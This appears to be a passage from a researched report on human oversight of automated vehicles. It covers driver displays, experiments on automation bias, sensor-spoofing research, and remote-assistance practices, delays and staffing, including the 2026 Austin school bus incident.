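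If spare capacity affects control, a display could improve awareness and still make the manoeuvre rougher. For example, if a detailed picture adds one point to a driver's capability but two points to the demands of the task, spare capacity falls by one point. People reported higher mental load with predicted paths in 2022 and with the comprehension messages in Avetisyan's experiment, so this is a real possibility. However, a driver may absorb the information well before a takeover and stop looking at the display by the time one begins.

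Liang and colleagues measured awareness and spare capacity but did not change either with a display, so their experiment cannot show what effect a display would have. The drivers also rated themselves after each takeover, so someone who had just braked violently may have reported low capability for that reason. The researchers counted longer and more frequent looks at the side mirrors as signs of low spare capacity, although a driver who is about to change lanes ought to check them. Finally, every takeover began with an alert. A supervising driver may get none, and awareness could matter far more when the driver has to notice the problem alone.

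### What supporters of transparency can fairly claim

The best evidence for showing people a system's reasoning comes from outside cars. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, covers 17 controlled experiments on safety-critical work. It found an overall trend in favour of transparency, with better situation awareness and performance and no added workload. This conclusion applies to people who respond to a system's proposals or supervise its work, but not to people who only monitor, although the review included experiments on them.

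Explanations that help people who approve a system's proposals may not help drivers of partly automated cars. A system that proposes an action and waits for approval gives its user a reason to read the explanation and time to do so. A partly automated car acts without waiting, and although its driver has formal authority over every action, in practice the driver mostly monitors.

Supporters can claim that explanations in cars help people understand a system that is working correctly. When a car stops for no visible reason, a short message about a pedestrian gives the person inside accurate and useful information, which could prevent a needless intervention.

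However, several of these experiments were designed with passengers in mind. In both the 2021 and 2022 video studies, Colley and colleagues expected people with good awareness to be less inclined to take over, and counted this as an advantage because the automation could carry on driving. That is a sensible aim for a fully driverless car. In a car that needs a supervising driver, discouraging people from taking over is good only when the car is driving correctly, and the car in these videos made no serious mistakes.

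People also spent little time with the displays. Even in the three-day study, each participant watched the simulated car for less than half an hour in total. Drivers of partly automated cars tend to become less attentive over weeks, so a display that people study carefully in a three-minute video may be one they rarely look at after a month of commuting. Colley and colleagues report that two 2023 studies by other researchers, which tested displays in real vehicles, found gains in usefulness and user experience. Those gains do not show that drivers keep looking at a display or that it helps them intervene.

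The experiments by Beller, Helldin and Koo come closest to testing oversight, because the researchers recorded how drivers controlled a car. All three found a benefit from at least one kind of message. On that evidence, a brief cue about the system's limits, or about the reason for a sudden action, can improve how drivers respond. None of the three displayed a detailed animated picture, so they do not show whether one would have the same effect.

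## Whether people notice when the displayed picture is wrong

A display based on the environment model repeats the model's errors. If the software has missed a cyclist, the screen shows an empty lane, and only someone who also looks at the road can tell the picture is wrong. In experiments, people react strongly to explanations that plainly contradict what they see. They do worse when they have to find the error themselves, and showing them more of the system's reasoning has mostly not helped.

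### Four kinds of error

When the system misses an object, such as a cyclist, the display shows nothing at that spot. To notice the error, the driver has to see the cyclist on the road and realize that the screen doesn't show it. This takes one comparison if the driver sees the cyclist first and then checks the screen, but a driver who starts with the screen can check every icon against the road, find them all correct and still miss the cyclist. The driver also needs to know which objects the display is meant to show, because designers leave some out on purpose.

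The opposite error is a phantom object, which is in the environment model but not on the road. The display shows an ordinary icon, so the driver at least knows where to look. To overrule the system, the driver needs a clear view of that spot and enough confidence to press the accelerator while the car is braking. At night or in fog, that confidence is hard to justify because the lidar or radar may have detected someone the driver can't see. Hitting a real pedestrian is far worse than stopping unnecessarily, so drivers have good reason to defer to the display here.

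When the system misclassifies an object, the icon is in the right place but has the wrong shape. A driver can notice this fairly easily but may not know whether it matters. Showing a van as a lorry probably changes nothing. In the Tempe crash, however, wrong labels led Uber's software to mispredict the pedestrian's path. To judge whether an error matters, a driver would have to know how the software predicts the movement of each type of object, which an icon does not show.

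Finally, the car's plan can be wrong even when the displayed picture is correct. For example, the screen may show a cyclist in the correct place while the car is about to drive into the cyclist's path. A driver who compares the screen with the road will find no error and may relax just when they need to intervene. Only a display of the planned path could reveal the mistake, and the driver would also need to judge independently what the car should do.

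### Explanations that contradict the road

In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested how passengers react when a car's explanations reveal its classification errors. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people took three automated rides of four to six minutes each. A voice announced nearby objects and gave reasons for the car's actions. On one ride it used vague terms such as "road user" and "traffic sign", which would hide most mistakes. On the other two it was specific, with 1 of 22 explanations wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 wrong on the other. It might call a pedestrian a cyclist or describe a green traffic light as switched off. The car drove correctly on all three rides.

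Participants could not take control, but they could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Average | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take control (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Anxiety and button presses were significantly higher on the ride with 12 errors than on either other ride. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations also made people feel less safe, but perceived safety did not differ significantly between the vague ride and either specific ride. Each ride followed a different route, which may account for some of the differences.

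Most people noticed that something was wrong, since 25 of the 39 described the explanations on the ride with 12 errors as implausible. It is less clear how many errors each person noticed. They pressed the button fewer than five times on average, so they responded to less than half of the errors even if every press marked a different one. They may have noticed others without feeling anxious about them.

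One participant felt less anxious with the vague terms because the car seemed to have "a better understanding of the surroundings". Vague wording can make a system look more competent than it is by hiding its mistakes.

Omeiza and colleagues treat anxiety as undesirable, which makes sense for passengers, but some anxiety could be useful for a supervising driver. One participant on the ride with 12 errors wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to check that the car was making the right decisions.

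Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, found a similar loss of confidence in a larger online study. Each of the 232 participants watched videos of nine traffic situations in three versions. The car drove correctly in all three, and only the explanation changed. For instance, when the car slowed for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason, and the third also gave the wrong action, merging right.

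| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car in this situation | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Confidence fell by about another half a point when the wrongly stated action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out.

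Kaufman and colleagues argue that ordinary people can often spot a car's errors because they understand driving, whereas spotting errors in a medical diagnosis takes expertise. They cite an earlier study of another kind of AI system, in which non-experts tended to believe wrong explanations. Their own study made errors unusually easy to notice, though, because each participant saw the same drive three times with different explanations. It also measured participants' opinions and did not ask them to identify errors.

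Participants would have had good reason to lose confidence in the driving if the car had planned its actions around a cyclist who was not there. If a separate language model had written the explanation afterwards, the mistake might have had nothing to do with the driving. Participants could not tell which had happened. The car drove correctly in every video, so wrong explanations made people less willing to rely on it when relying on it would have been right.

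In both studies the errors were easy to find, because a voice spoke them aloud. A driver has to search for a missing icon.

### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

People can understand a system better and still be worse at catching its errors. In four experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with the help of a statistical model. Everyone saw the details of each flat and the model's predicted price. Some also saw how the model calculated that price, such as the $350,000 it added for every bathroom in a New York flat.

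The model did well on ordinary flats, and people who had its help made better estimates than people who did not. The researchers then showed participants a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's workings stayed closer to the wrong price than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result. The bathroom figure that caused the mistake was on their screens. People who saw the workings of a simple version of the model were the best at predicting its output, but this did not help them notice when that output was wrong.

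Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers in the workings distracted people from the unusual combination of rooms. In their third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates for all the flats before learning about the model. This time, those who saw the workings corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who did not. In the fourth, some people saw a message pointing out the unusual combination. The message led them to depart further from the model's wrong price, and seeing the workings no longer made a clear difference.

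Pricing a flat is very different from supervising a car, and a list of numbers is closer to a detailed written explanation than to an animated picture of a street. The third experiment still supports looking at the road before the display, because a driver who has already judged the scene may be less likely to accept what the display shows.

### Catching bad advice about uncrewed vehicles

Experiments at the University of Western Australia come closer to a driver's problem, because participants had to find errors by comparing a display with a map. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain could change all of these. An automated aid recommended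 one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time.

For half the missions, students saw a simple display of how heavily the aid weighted each factor. For the other half, a fuller display also showed how it had scored the vehicles and which conditions it had taken into account. If the aid overlooked a condition, that condition's symbol appeared on the map but not on the fuller display. To catch the error, students had to notice that the symbol was missing, as a driver must notice when the screen omits a cyclist.

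The table shows the results for the 64 students who received no information about the aid's confidence.

| | Simple display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 85% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |

In 100 missions, the aid gives correct advice 75 times and wrong advice 25 times. The students' correct decisions therefore rose from:

- 75 × 0.85 + 25 × 0.72 = 81.75 with the simple display, to
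- 75 × 0.91 + 25 × 0.73 = 86.5 with the fuller one.

Of the 4.75 extra correct decisions, 4.5 came from accepting good advice. Across all 131 students, the fuller display also led to faster decisions, lower workload and more trust. It would help someone who tends to reject good advice, but it would do almost nothing for a supervising driver whose main job is to catch errors.

The other 67 students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. Their training explained that these meant 90 and 60 per cent, and the labels were accurate. They rejected 74 per cent of the wrong advice when the aid was somewhat confident, but only 64 per cent when it was highly confident. In every 100 missions, 20 of the 25 wrong recommendations had the lower label and 5 the higher one:

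- wrong advice rejected = 20 × 0.74 + 5 × 0.64 = 18 out of 25, or 72 per cent

The group with labels caught about as many errors as the group without them, though the labels may have changed which errors people caught. Tatasciore and colleagues also describe a more favourable result from McGuirl and Sarter, whose pilots were less prone to automation bias when they saw an aid's changing confidence during icing. However, many of those pilots disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, even though the aid was sometimes right.

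Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined six of the group's experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025). Fuller displays helped people accept correct advice but did not help them reject wrong advice, and made them more inclined to agree with the aid. In another of the group's experiments, more information did help people reject wrong advice from a less reliable aid, but not from a highly reliable one. A supervising driver is closer to the second case, because the car is right nearly all the time.

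Fuller displays may also discourage people from checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), participants could give up some of their payment to check the aid's advice with a calculator. Those given more information about the aid's reasoning checked less often and did not make more correct decisions. When a wrong decision cost more money, people checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice. Drivers risk much more than a lost bonus, but it may not feel that way after months without a problem.

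Displays also do not make up for a lack of time. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. The fuller display improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from the shorter limit. Even 12 seconds is ten times as long as a driver has to react to an obstacle 100 metres ahead at motorway speed.

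Drivers may well catch fewer errors than these students did. In the experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, the aid was wrong in a fifth to a quarter of the missions, whereas a good automated car might go months without a dangerous mistake. The students also had to make a decision on every mission, which is not required of someone supervising a car.

### When someone deceives the sensors

Attackers can also cause perception errors on purpose. Combining sensors offers some protection, because a false measurement from one sensor should conflict with those from the others. This assumes that an attacker can't mislead all the sensors at once. But Chen, Liu and Li (2021) showed in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that one attack could mislead a camera and a lidar together. They tested it on the fusion software in several open-source driving systems.

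Khan (2026), in *SoK*, reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and finds that research has moved from attacks on single sensors towards attacks on several at once. Khan also finds that defences rarely check whether the sensors agree, and that few studies have tested attacks under real-world conditions. The studies therefore show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed on the road.

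If an attack makes all the sensors, including the backups, agree on something false, a test for conflict between them won't detect the attack. The software may then assign high confidence to a false model of the environment, and the display will show that model just as it would show a true one. A driver looking through the windscreen may be the only check left, because an attack that fools the software may not fool a person.

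### When the driver is an independent check

Two checks are independent if one is no more likely to fail when the other fails. A driver and a camera both depend on light, so poor visibility can make them fail together. The hypothetical figures below cover a million encounters with cyclists, 1 per cent of them in fog.

| | Encounters | Missed by the system | Missed by the driver too |
|---|---|---|---|
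| Clear weather | 990,000 | 495 (1 in 2,000) | 10 (1 in 50 of those) |
| Fog | 10,000 | 500 (1 in 20) | 250 (1 in 2 of those) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 995 | 260 |

This driver misses 2.5 per cent of cyclists over all the encounters. If the driver and the system failed independently, the driver would also miss 2.5 per cent of the 995 cyclists the system misses, or about 25. The driver actually misses 260 of them, nearly all in fog.

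The display can also make the driver a less independent check on the car. If it colours every road user the car has detected on the windscreen, the colours draw the driver's eyes to them, and a cyclist the car missed may get less attention than with no display. A driver who does see the cyclist may still assume that the car will respond, as many drivers apparently did in the test-track study where 21 people hit an obstacle they were looking at.

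The driver is therefore most useful as a check on the system when visibility is good and the driver can see the road directly, has enough time, and judges the scene independently of the display. All of these conditions could hold when someone deliberately deceives the sensors in clear weather, but they may all be absent when the system misses a cyclist in fog.

### Designs that point to possible errors

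Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' message about unusual flats helped people by showing them where to look, without giving the right price. A display of sensor conflict could help drivers in the same way. In the earlier example, where the radar put the van at 50 metres and the camera software found something at 38, the screen could shade the road between the two distances. This would not show which sensor was right, but a driver who looked there might see the cyclist.

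None of the experiments described here tested such a display, so this is an argument by analogy. The confidence labels in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment suggest a risk, because people might check less carefully wherever the screen shows no conflict. Suppose drivers without the shading catch 50 per cent of the objects the system misses. With it, they catch 80 per cent of the misses that it marks but only 40 per cent of the rest. If the shading marks a share f of all misses, then:

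- share caught = 80f + 40(1 − f) = 40 + 40f per cent

This is more than 50 per cent only if f is above a quarter. If the sensors usually fail together, as in fog or under a coordinated attack, the display could leave drivers worse off.

Some simpler remedies have not helped. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. When Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose the fuller display for each mission, participants chose it 41 per cent of the time and were no more accurate. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes an experiment in which people whose trust was inappropriate were told to slow down and check the display carefully, but this did not improve their accuracy either.

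Leaving more of the decision to people does not reliably help. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues compared people who received recommendations with people who did not. Those without recommendations seemed to examine the additional information more closely, but it improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

A second system with its own sensors could provide a more independent check by warning the driver when it detects a hazard that the main system does not plan to avoid. The Volvo's own collision warning, which Uber had disabled, might have done this in Tempe. If the second system only warned the driver, it could not issue conflicting brake commands, but it could still give false alarms, and its radar might interfere with the main system's.

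## How remote operators oversee vehicles through what the vehicle sends them

The remote operator of a driverless vehicle sees only what the vehicle sends, usually compressed video and often a question or a proposed path. That can be enough to help a stopped car, which can wait for an answer. Remote help is too slow to prevent an imminent crash, and a wrong answer can restart a car that was right to stop, as happened in Austin in January 2026.

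### Driving, assisting and monitoring

Future Transport News, reporting on a tutorial by two University of Warwick researchers, distinguishes three kinds of remote work. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance, as the German company Vay does with low-speed vehicles. In remote assistance, a person answers the vehicle's requests for help while the software keeps driving. In remote monitoring, a person watches the vehicles for anomalies but doesn't control them.

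Some companies combine these roles. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can give only information or advice. Tesla wrote that its operators may drive a robotaxi as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 mph, but said that nobody had used it outside training.

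Waymo's remote assistants take requests from a shared pool rather than watching moving cars for mistakes, and each exchange usually lasts a few seconds. If the software misses a cyclist without detecting any uncertainty, it sends no request and no assistant checks the scene. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, calls this the first serious safety concern with remote assistance, because the car has to detect when it needs help.

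### What reaches the operator

The vehicle's connection carries far less data than its sensors produce. If a mobile network reliably carries 20 million bits a second from the car, that is enough for about four high-definition video streams, but only 1/1,300 of the data rate estimated earlier for Waymo's cameras. The software has to compress the images heavily, leave out some cameras or send fewer frames, so small details, such as a distant hand signal, may be lost. If the connection weakens, the software has to reduce the quality further or let the video lag. Nuro, another of the seven developers, says its system adapts to changing network conditions.

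Companies give remote staff different information alongside the video. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its tool lets staff see and hear what the driving system does, and see what it plans to do next. When a car from Motional, another developer, meets unusual traffic controls, it stops and sends a description of the situation with a proposed plan. A remote assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Waymo's requests to staff range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

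A supervising driver can see the road without relying on the car's sensors or software. A remote assistant watching live video relies on the car's cameras, but not on its software to interpret the scene. The assistant may spot a cyclist the detector missed, but dirt on the lens can hide the cyclist from both. If the assistant receives only detected objects or a proposed path, the display will reflect any error in the car's environment model, and the assistant will have nothing to compare it against.

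### How long the signals take

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collects the delays that the companies reported. These are one-way transmission times and exclude the time an assistant takes to read a request and answer it.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, centres in the US | 150 ms | Not given |
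| Waymo, centres in the Philippines | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It also notes that no research or federal standard has set a limit on delay for remote assistance.

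A signal takes half a second to travel to the Philippines and back, during which a car moving at 15 metres a second covers 7.5 metres. If a remote driver reacted in 1.14 seconds, as the test operators described earlier did, the car would travel another 17 metres. A car that has already stopped covers no distance during the delay, but the scene may change before the operator's answer arrives.

Markey's office treats the longer transmission delay for Waymo's staff abroad as a safety risk. Waymo replies that it does not use remote driving, which is much more sensitive to delay. Waymo has the better argument for ordinary requests, since the extra tenth of a second is small compared with the seconds an assistant needs to understand the scene. The delay would matter much more if the staff had to prevent collisions.

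### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side, were extended. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo car's right before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind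 it did the same, and no crash occurred.

Five human drivers who could see the bus directly also broke the law that morning, so a direct view did not guarantee the right decision. But the Waymo car had already made the right decision, then drove on after a person gave it false information.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the evidence. The preliminary account does not describe which images the assistant saw, whether the lights and stop arms were visible in them, or how long the assistant took to answer. It also omits the software's own estimate of whether the signals were active. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

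Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had left the remote assistant with outdated information. A delay seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because Waymo reports a typical delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and the stop arms were still out when the car passed. The office also asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence. Waymo requires only a local licence for its assistants in the Philippines, but this assistant was in Michigan.

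The remote operator's answer may also be only part of a wider problem. Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles a month earlier because of similar incidents. Waymo said a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then proceeding, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says Austin's school district has counted at least 19 violations. The NTSB has since added a 25 March incident to its investigation, as Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports. The number of these cases that involved a remote answer is not public.

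### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

The Austin prompt combined two questions, whether the object was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" is correct if either part is false. An assistant who recognised the bus but could not make out its lights might also choose "No" if the only alternative is "Yes". The NTSB has not described what other choices the assistant had.

The wording also leaves out the consequence of the answer, so an assistant asked to identify a bus may not realise that "No" will send the car past it, although training may cover this. Asking "May the car pass this stopped school bus?" would make this consequence clearer, but the assistant would have to work out which facts matter.

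All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. This claim is most plausible when the vehicle can check the advice with its own sensors. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited to take a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. In Austin, by contrast, the car was relying on the remote operator for the fact it needed to judge whether driving on was safe.

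It could still have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Suppose the software puts the chance of active signals at 90 per cent, and an assistant gives the right answer 98 per cent of the time. The two ways of getting a "No" are:

- the signals are active and the assistant is wrong: 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018
- the signals are not active and the assistant is right: 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098

The chance that the signals are active after a "No" is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or 16 per cent. That is far too high to drive past children to save a short wait. If the software's initial estimate had been 50 per cent, the chance after a "No" would be only 2 per cent. So whether a "No" justifies driving on can depend on the initial estimate.

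A second assistant could help when the first one contradicts the software. If both said "No" and their errors were independent, the 16 per cent would fall to about 0.4 per cent. But both assistants would probably watch the same video, so a blurred image could mislead them both. It would be simpler to ask about the bus and its signals separately and to include "cannot tell" as an answer that keeps the car stopped.

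Short questions take little time to read, and they point to the part of the scene where the software's output is uncertain. In the earlier experiment on flat prices, this kind of pointer helped people correct a model's mistakes. But short questions also make the assistant less likely to look at anything else, such as a child running towards the bus.

Koopman argues that companies describe these exchanges as advice when some are life-and-death decisions. His examples include judging the colour of a traffic light and deciding whether a shape on the road is a person. He writes that in January 2024 a Waymo car ran a red light after an incorrect remote command, and a moped rider with a green light fell and slid. No one reported an injury.

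### A collision too sudden for remote help

Eleven days after the Austin incident, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between that car and the one in front of it. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but still hit her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

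All the remote assistant's reported actions came after the impact. The assistant, also in Novi, called emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

At 17 mph, a car travels about 15 metres in two seconds, so even a very fast exchange with a remote operator would probably have come too late. Waymo says it does not design remote assistance to avoid collisions. The NTSB is still investigating whether the car itself should have acted differently.

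Decisions after a collision can also be dangerous. In an earlier crash in San Francisco, a pedestrian was trapped under a robotaxi from Cruise's now-closed service. According to Koopman, the car alerted its remote centre but started to pull over without waiting for an answer, and dragged the pedestrian. A remote operator with a suitable view might have stopped the manoeuvre, but only if the car had waited.

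### Highlighting objects for remote assistants

In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) tested whether boxes and colours could help a remote assistant understand why a car has stopped. In the study, run at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), 114 people imagined they were remote assistants and watched videos from an automated car's simulated front camera. In each of seven scenes, the car came to a safe stop, for example because of roadworks or a crowd of pedestrians.

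One group saw boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, another saw those objects coloured in, a third saw both, and a fourth saw plain video. Brandt and colleagues call the colouring "saliency mapping", but it covered whole objects in red or yellow, so it was not a true heat map.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Plain video | Boxes | Colouring | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and predictability | 3.13 | 3.18 | 3.17 | 3.08 |
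| Trust | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.20 | 3.16 |
| Complacency | 2.82 | 2.75 | 3.14 | 3.03 |

The highlighting made no significant difference to understanding, trust or self-rated situation awareness. Complacency differed slightly across the four groups overall, but no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. It is also unclear which groups were more complacent, because the paper's discussion describes complacency as lowest without boxes, while its table puts it lowest with boxes and highest with colouring alone.

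The test demanded little of participants. They had no decision to make, the highlighting contained no errors, and they could see most of the relevant objects without help. Brandt and colleagues suggest that highlighting may be more useful in bad weather, and cite a 2025 study by Schrank and colleagues in which it improved awareness in fog or rain. That makes sense if lidar or radar detects objects that the video barely shows. But the assistant then has to trust that those objects are there, because the video is too poor to confirm them.

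### How many vehicles one person can serve

Remote assistance is cheaper than putting an operator in every car because most cars need no help at any given moment. Suppose one operator serves 40 vehicles. Each vehicle sends a help request once every two hours on average, and the operator takes an average of one minute to answer.

- Requests = 40 / 2 = 20 an hour
- Load = 20 × 1 minute / 60 minutes = 33 per cent
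- Mean wait = load / (1 − load) × answer time = 0.33 / 0.67 × 60 s = 30 s

The calculation assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, and that some answers take much longer than others. Under these assumptions, two-thirds of requests get attention immediately, and the rest wait 90 seconds on average. If every answer took exactly one minute, the mean wait across all requests would be 15 seconds.

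A car that has stopped somewhere safe can wait thirty seconds, but one about to hit something may have only one or two, so it cannot use this service even when the operator is free.

Waits grow much faster than the number of vehicles:

| Vehicles per operator | Load | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 30 s |
| 80 | 67% | 2 min |
| 100 | 83% | 5 min |

Sharing requests between operators makes waits much shorter. If two operators serve 80 vehicles together, each still has a load of 33 per cent, but the mean wait falls from 30 to 7.5 seconds.

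Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. At the request rate in the example, 70 people sharing the work would almost never keep a car waiting. Waymo's figure contradicts a speaker in the Warwick tutorial, who said that the company was believed to have one operator per car.

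The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that cars request help independently. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections, according to School Bus Fleet. If 300 cars asked for help at once and all 70 assistants could answer, taking a minute per request, the last cars would wait about four minutes. The wait could be longer in practice, because only assistants with the right certification can take a given request.

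Some problems also need a person on the scene. When a Waymo car stopped near a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer had to get in and drive it to a nearby car park while in contact with the company. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Although that is a reasonable time for moving a stalled car, it is a long delay for an officer responding to a shooting.

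### Supervising a manoeuvre that cannot wait

In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) studied an arrangement in which remote supervisors watch automated cars merge on motorways. They used sensor data from 1 August 2018 to simulate a day of traffic at 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties.

A car got a supervisor only if it and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within five seconds. The table shows the largest number of supervisors needed at any moment in Los Angeles County, for cars that do not communicate with each other.

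| Automated share of traffic | Supervisors for risky merges | Supervisors at one per car |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 | 5,067 |
| 50% | 48 | 10,181 |
| 75% | 67 | 15,329 |

Across all the scenarios, supervising only risky merges reduced the number of people needed by more than 99 per cent. Cars that communicated and made room for each other usually needed even fewer supervisors.

A merging car cannot join a queue, so Hickert and colleagues also calculated the share of merges that would find every supervisor busy and go unsupervised. If a is the average number of supervisors the merges would occupy with unlimited staff, and k is the number available, then:

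- unsupervised share = (aᵏ / k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

When a is 10, ten supervisors leave 21 per cent of merges unsupervised. Twenty supervisors reduce that to 0.2 per cent, and 30 to about two in ten million. A safe service would therefore need many people who are idle most of the time and may become bored.

The simulation estimates how many supervisors are needed but does not test whether they would prevent any crashes. Hickert and colleagues justify the five-second limit partly with the meta-analysis of takeover times by Zhang and colleagues, in which over 80 per cent of the mean times were shorter. Those drivers were sitting in the car, whereas a remote supervisor would have to understand an unfamiliar scene from video within the same five seconds, then move on to another car. Hickert and colleagues left such human factors, including breaks and time between tasks, to later work,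 so their staffing figures are best read as a lower limit.

### What the companies did not disclose

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its vehicles receive remote help. His findings come from his own office, not a committee, though they are sometimes called a Senate report. The office described a "patchwork" of practices with no federal standards. For example, Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

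Waymo argued that people would learn little about its cars from the raw number of requests, because the software resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. That is a reason to also publish how many requests people answer. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent. The mix of problems has therefore changed, but the total number of interactions may not have fallen.

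The number of remote assistants limits how much help Waymo's cars can receive. The cars drive about 6.4 million kilometres a week, or 38,000 an hour, and 70 assistants provide at most 252,000 seconds of work an hour, or 6.6 seconds per kilometre. At an average of 25 km/h, assistants could be attending to a car for no more than about 5 per cent of its driving time, so Human Progress is right that these are not remote-controlled cars.

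But if each answer took ten seconds, the same staff could still give one every 1.5 kilometres. Cruise's cars in San Francisco needed a remote intervention every 4 to 8 kilometres, according to figures that Hickert and colleagues cite. At that rate, 40 cars averaging 25 km/h would make 125 to 250 requests an hour. If each answer took a minute, the fleet would need three to five operators instead of one.

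### Laws on remote supervision

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate it remotely and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch it constantly. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry, it must first bring itself to a safe state. It must then propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge the situation and decide whether to approve. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has approved it.

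In the Austin case, a request of this kind would have been to approve passing a stopped school bus, so the assistant would have known what the answer would make the car do. However, the car would have sent that request only if its software had already concluded that passing was illegal, and the software was uncertain whether it was. Relying on approval is also risky because, in the experiments on uncrewed vehicles, people often accepted wrong recommendations.

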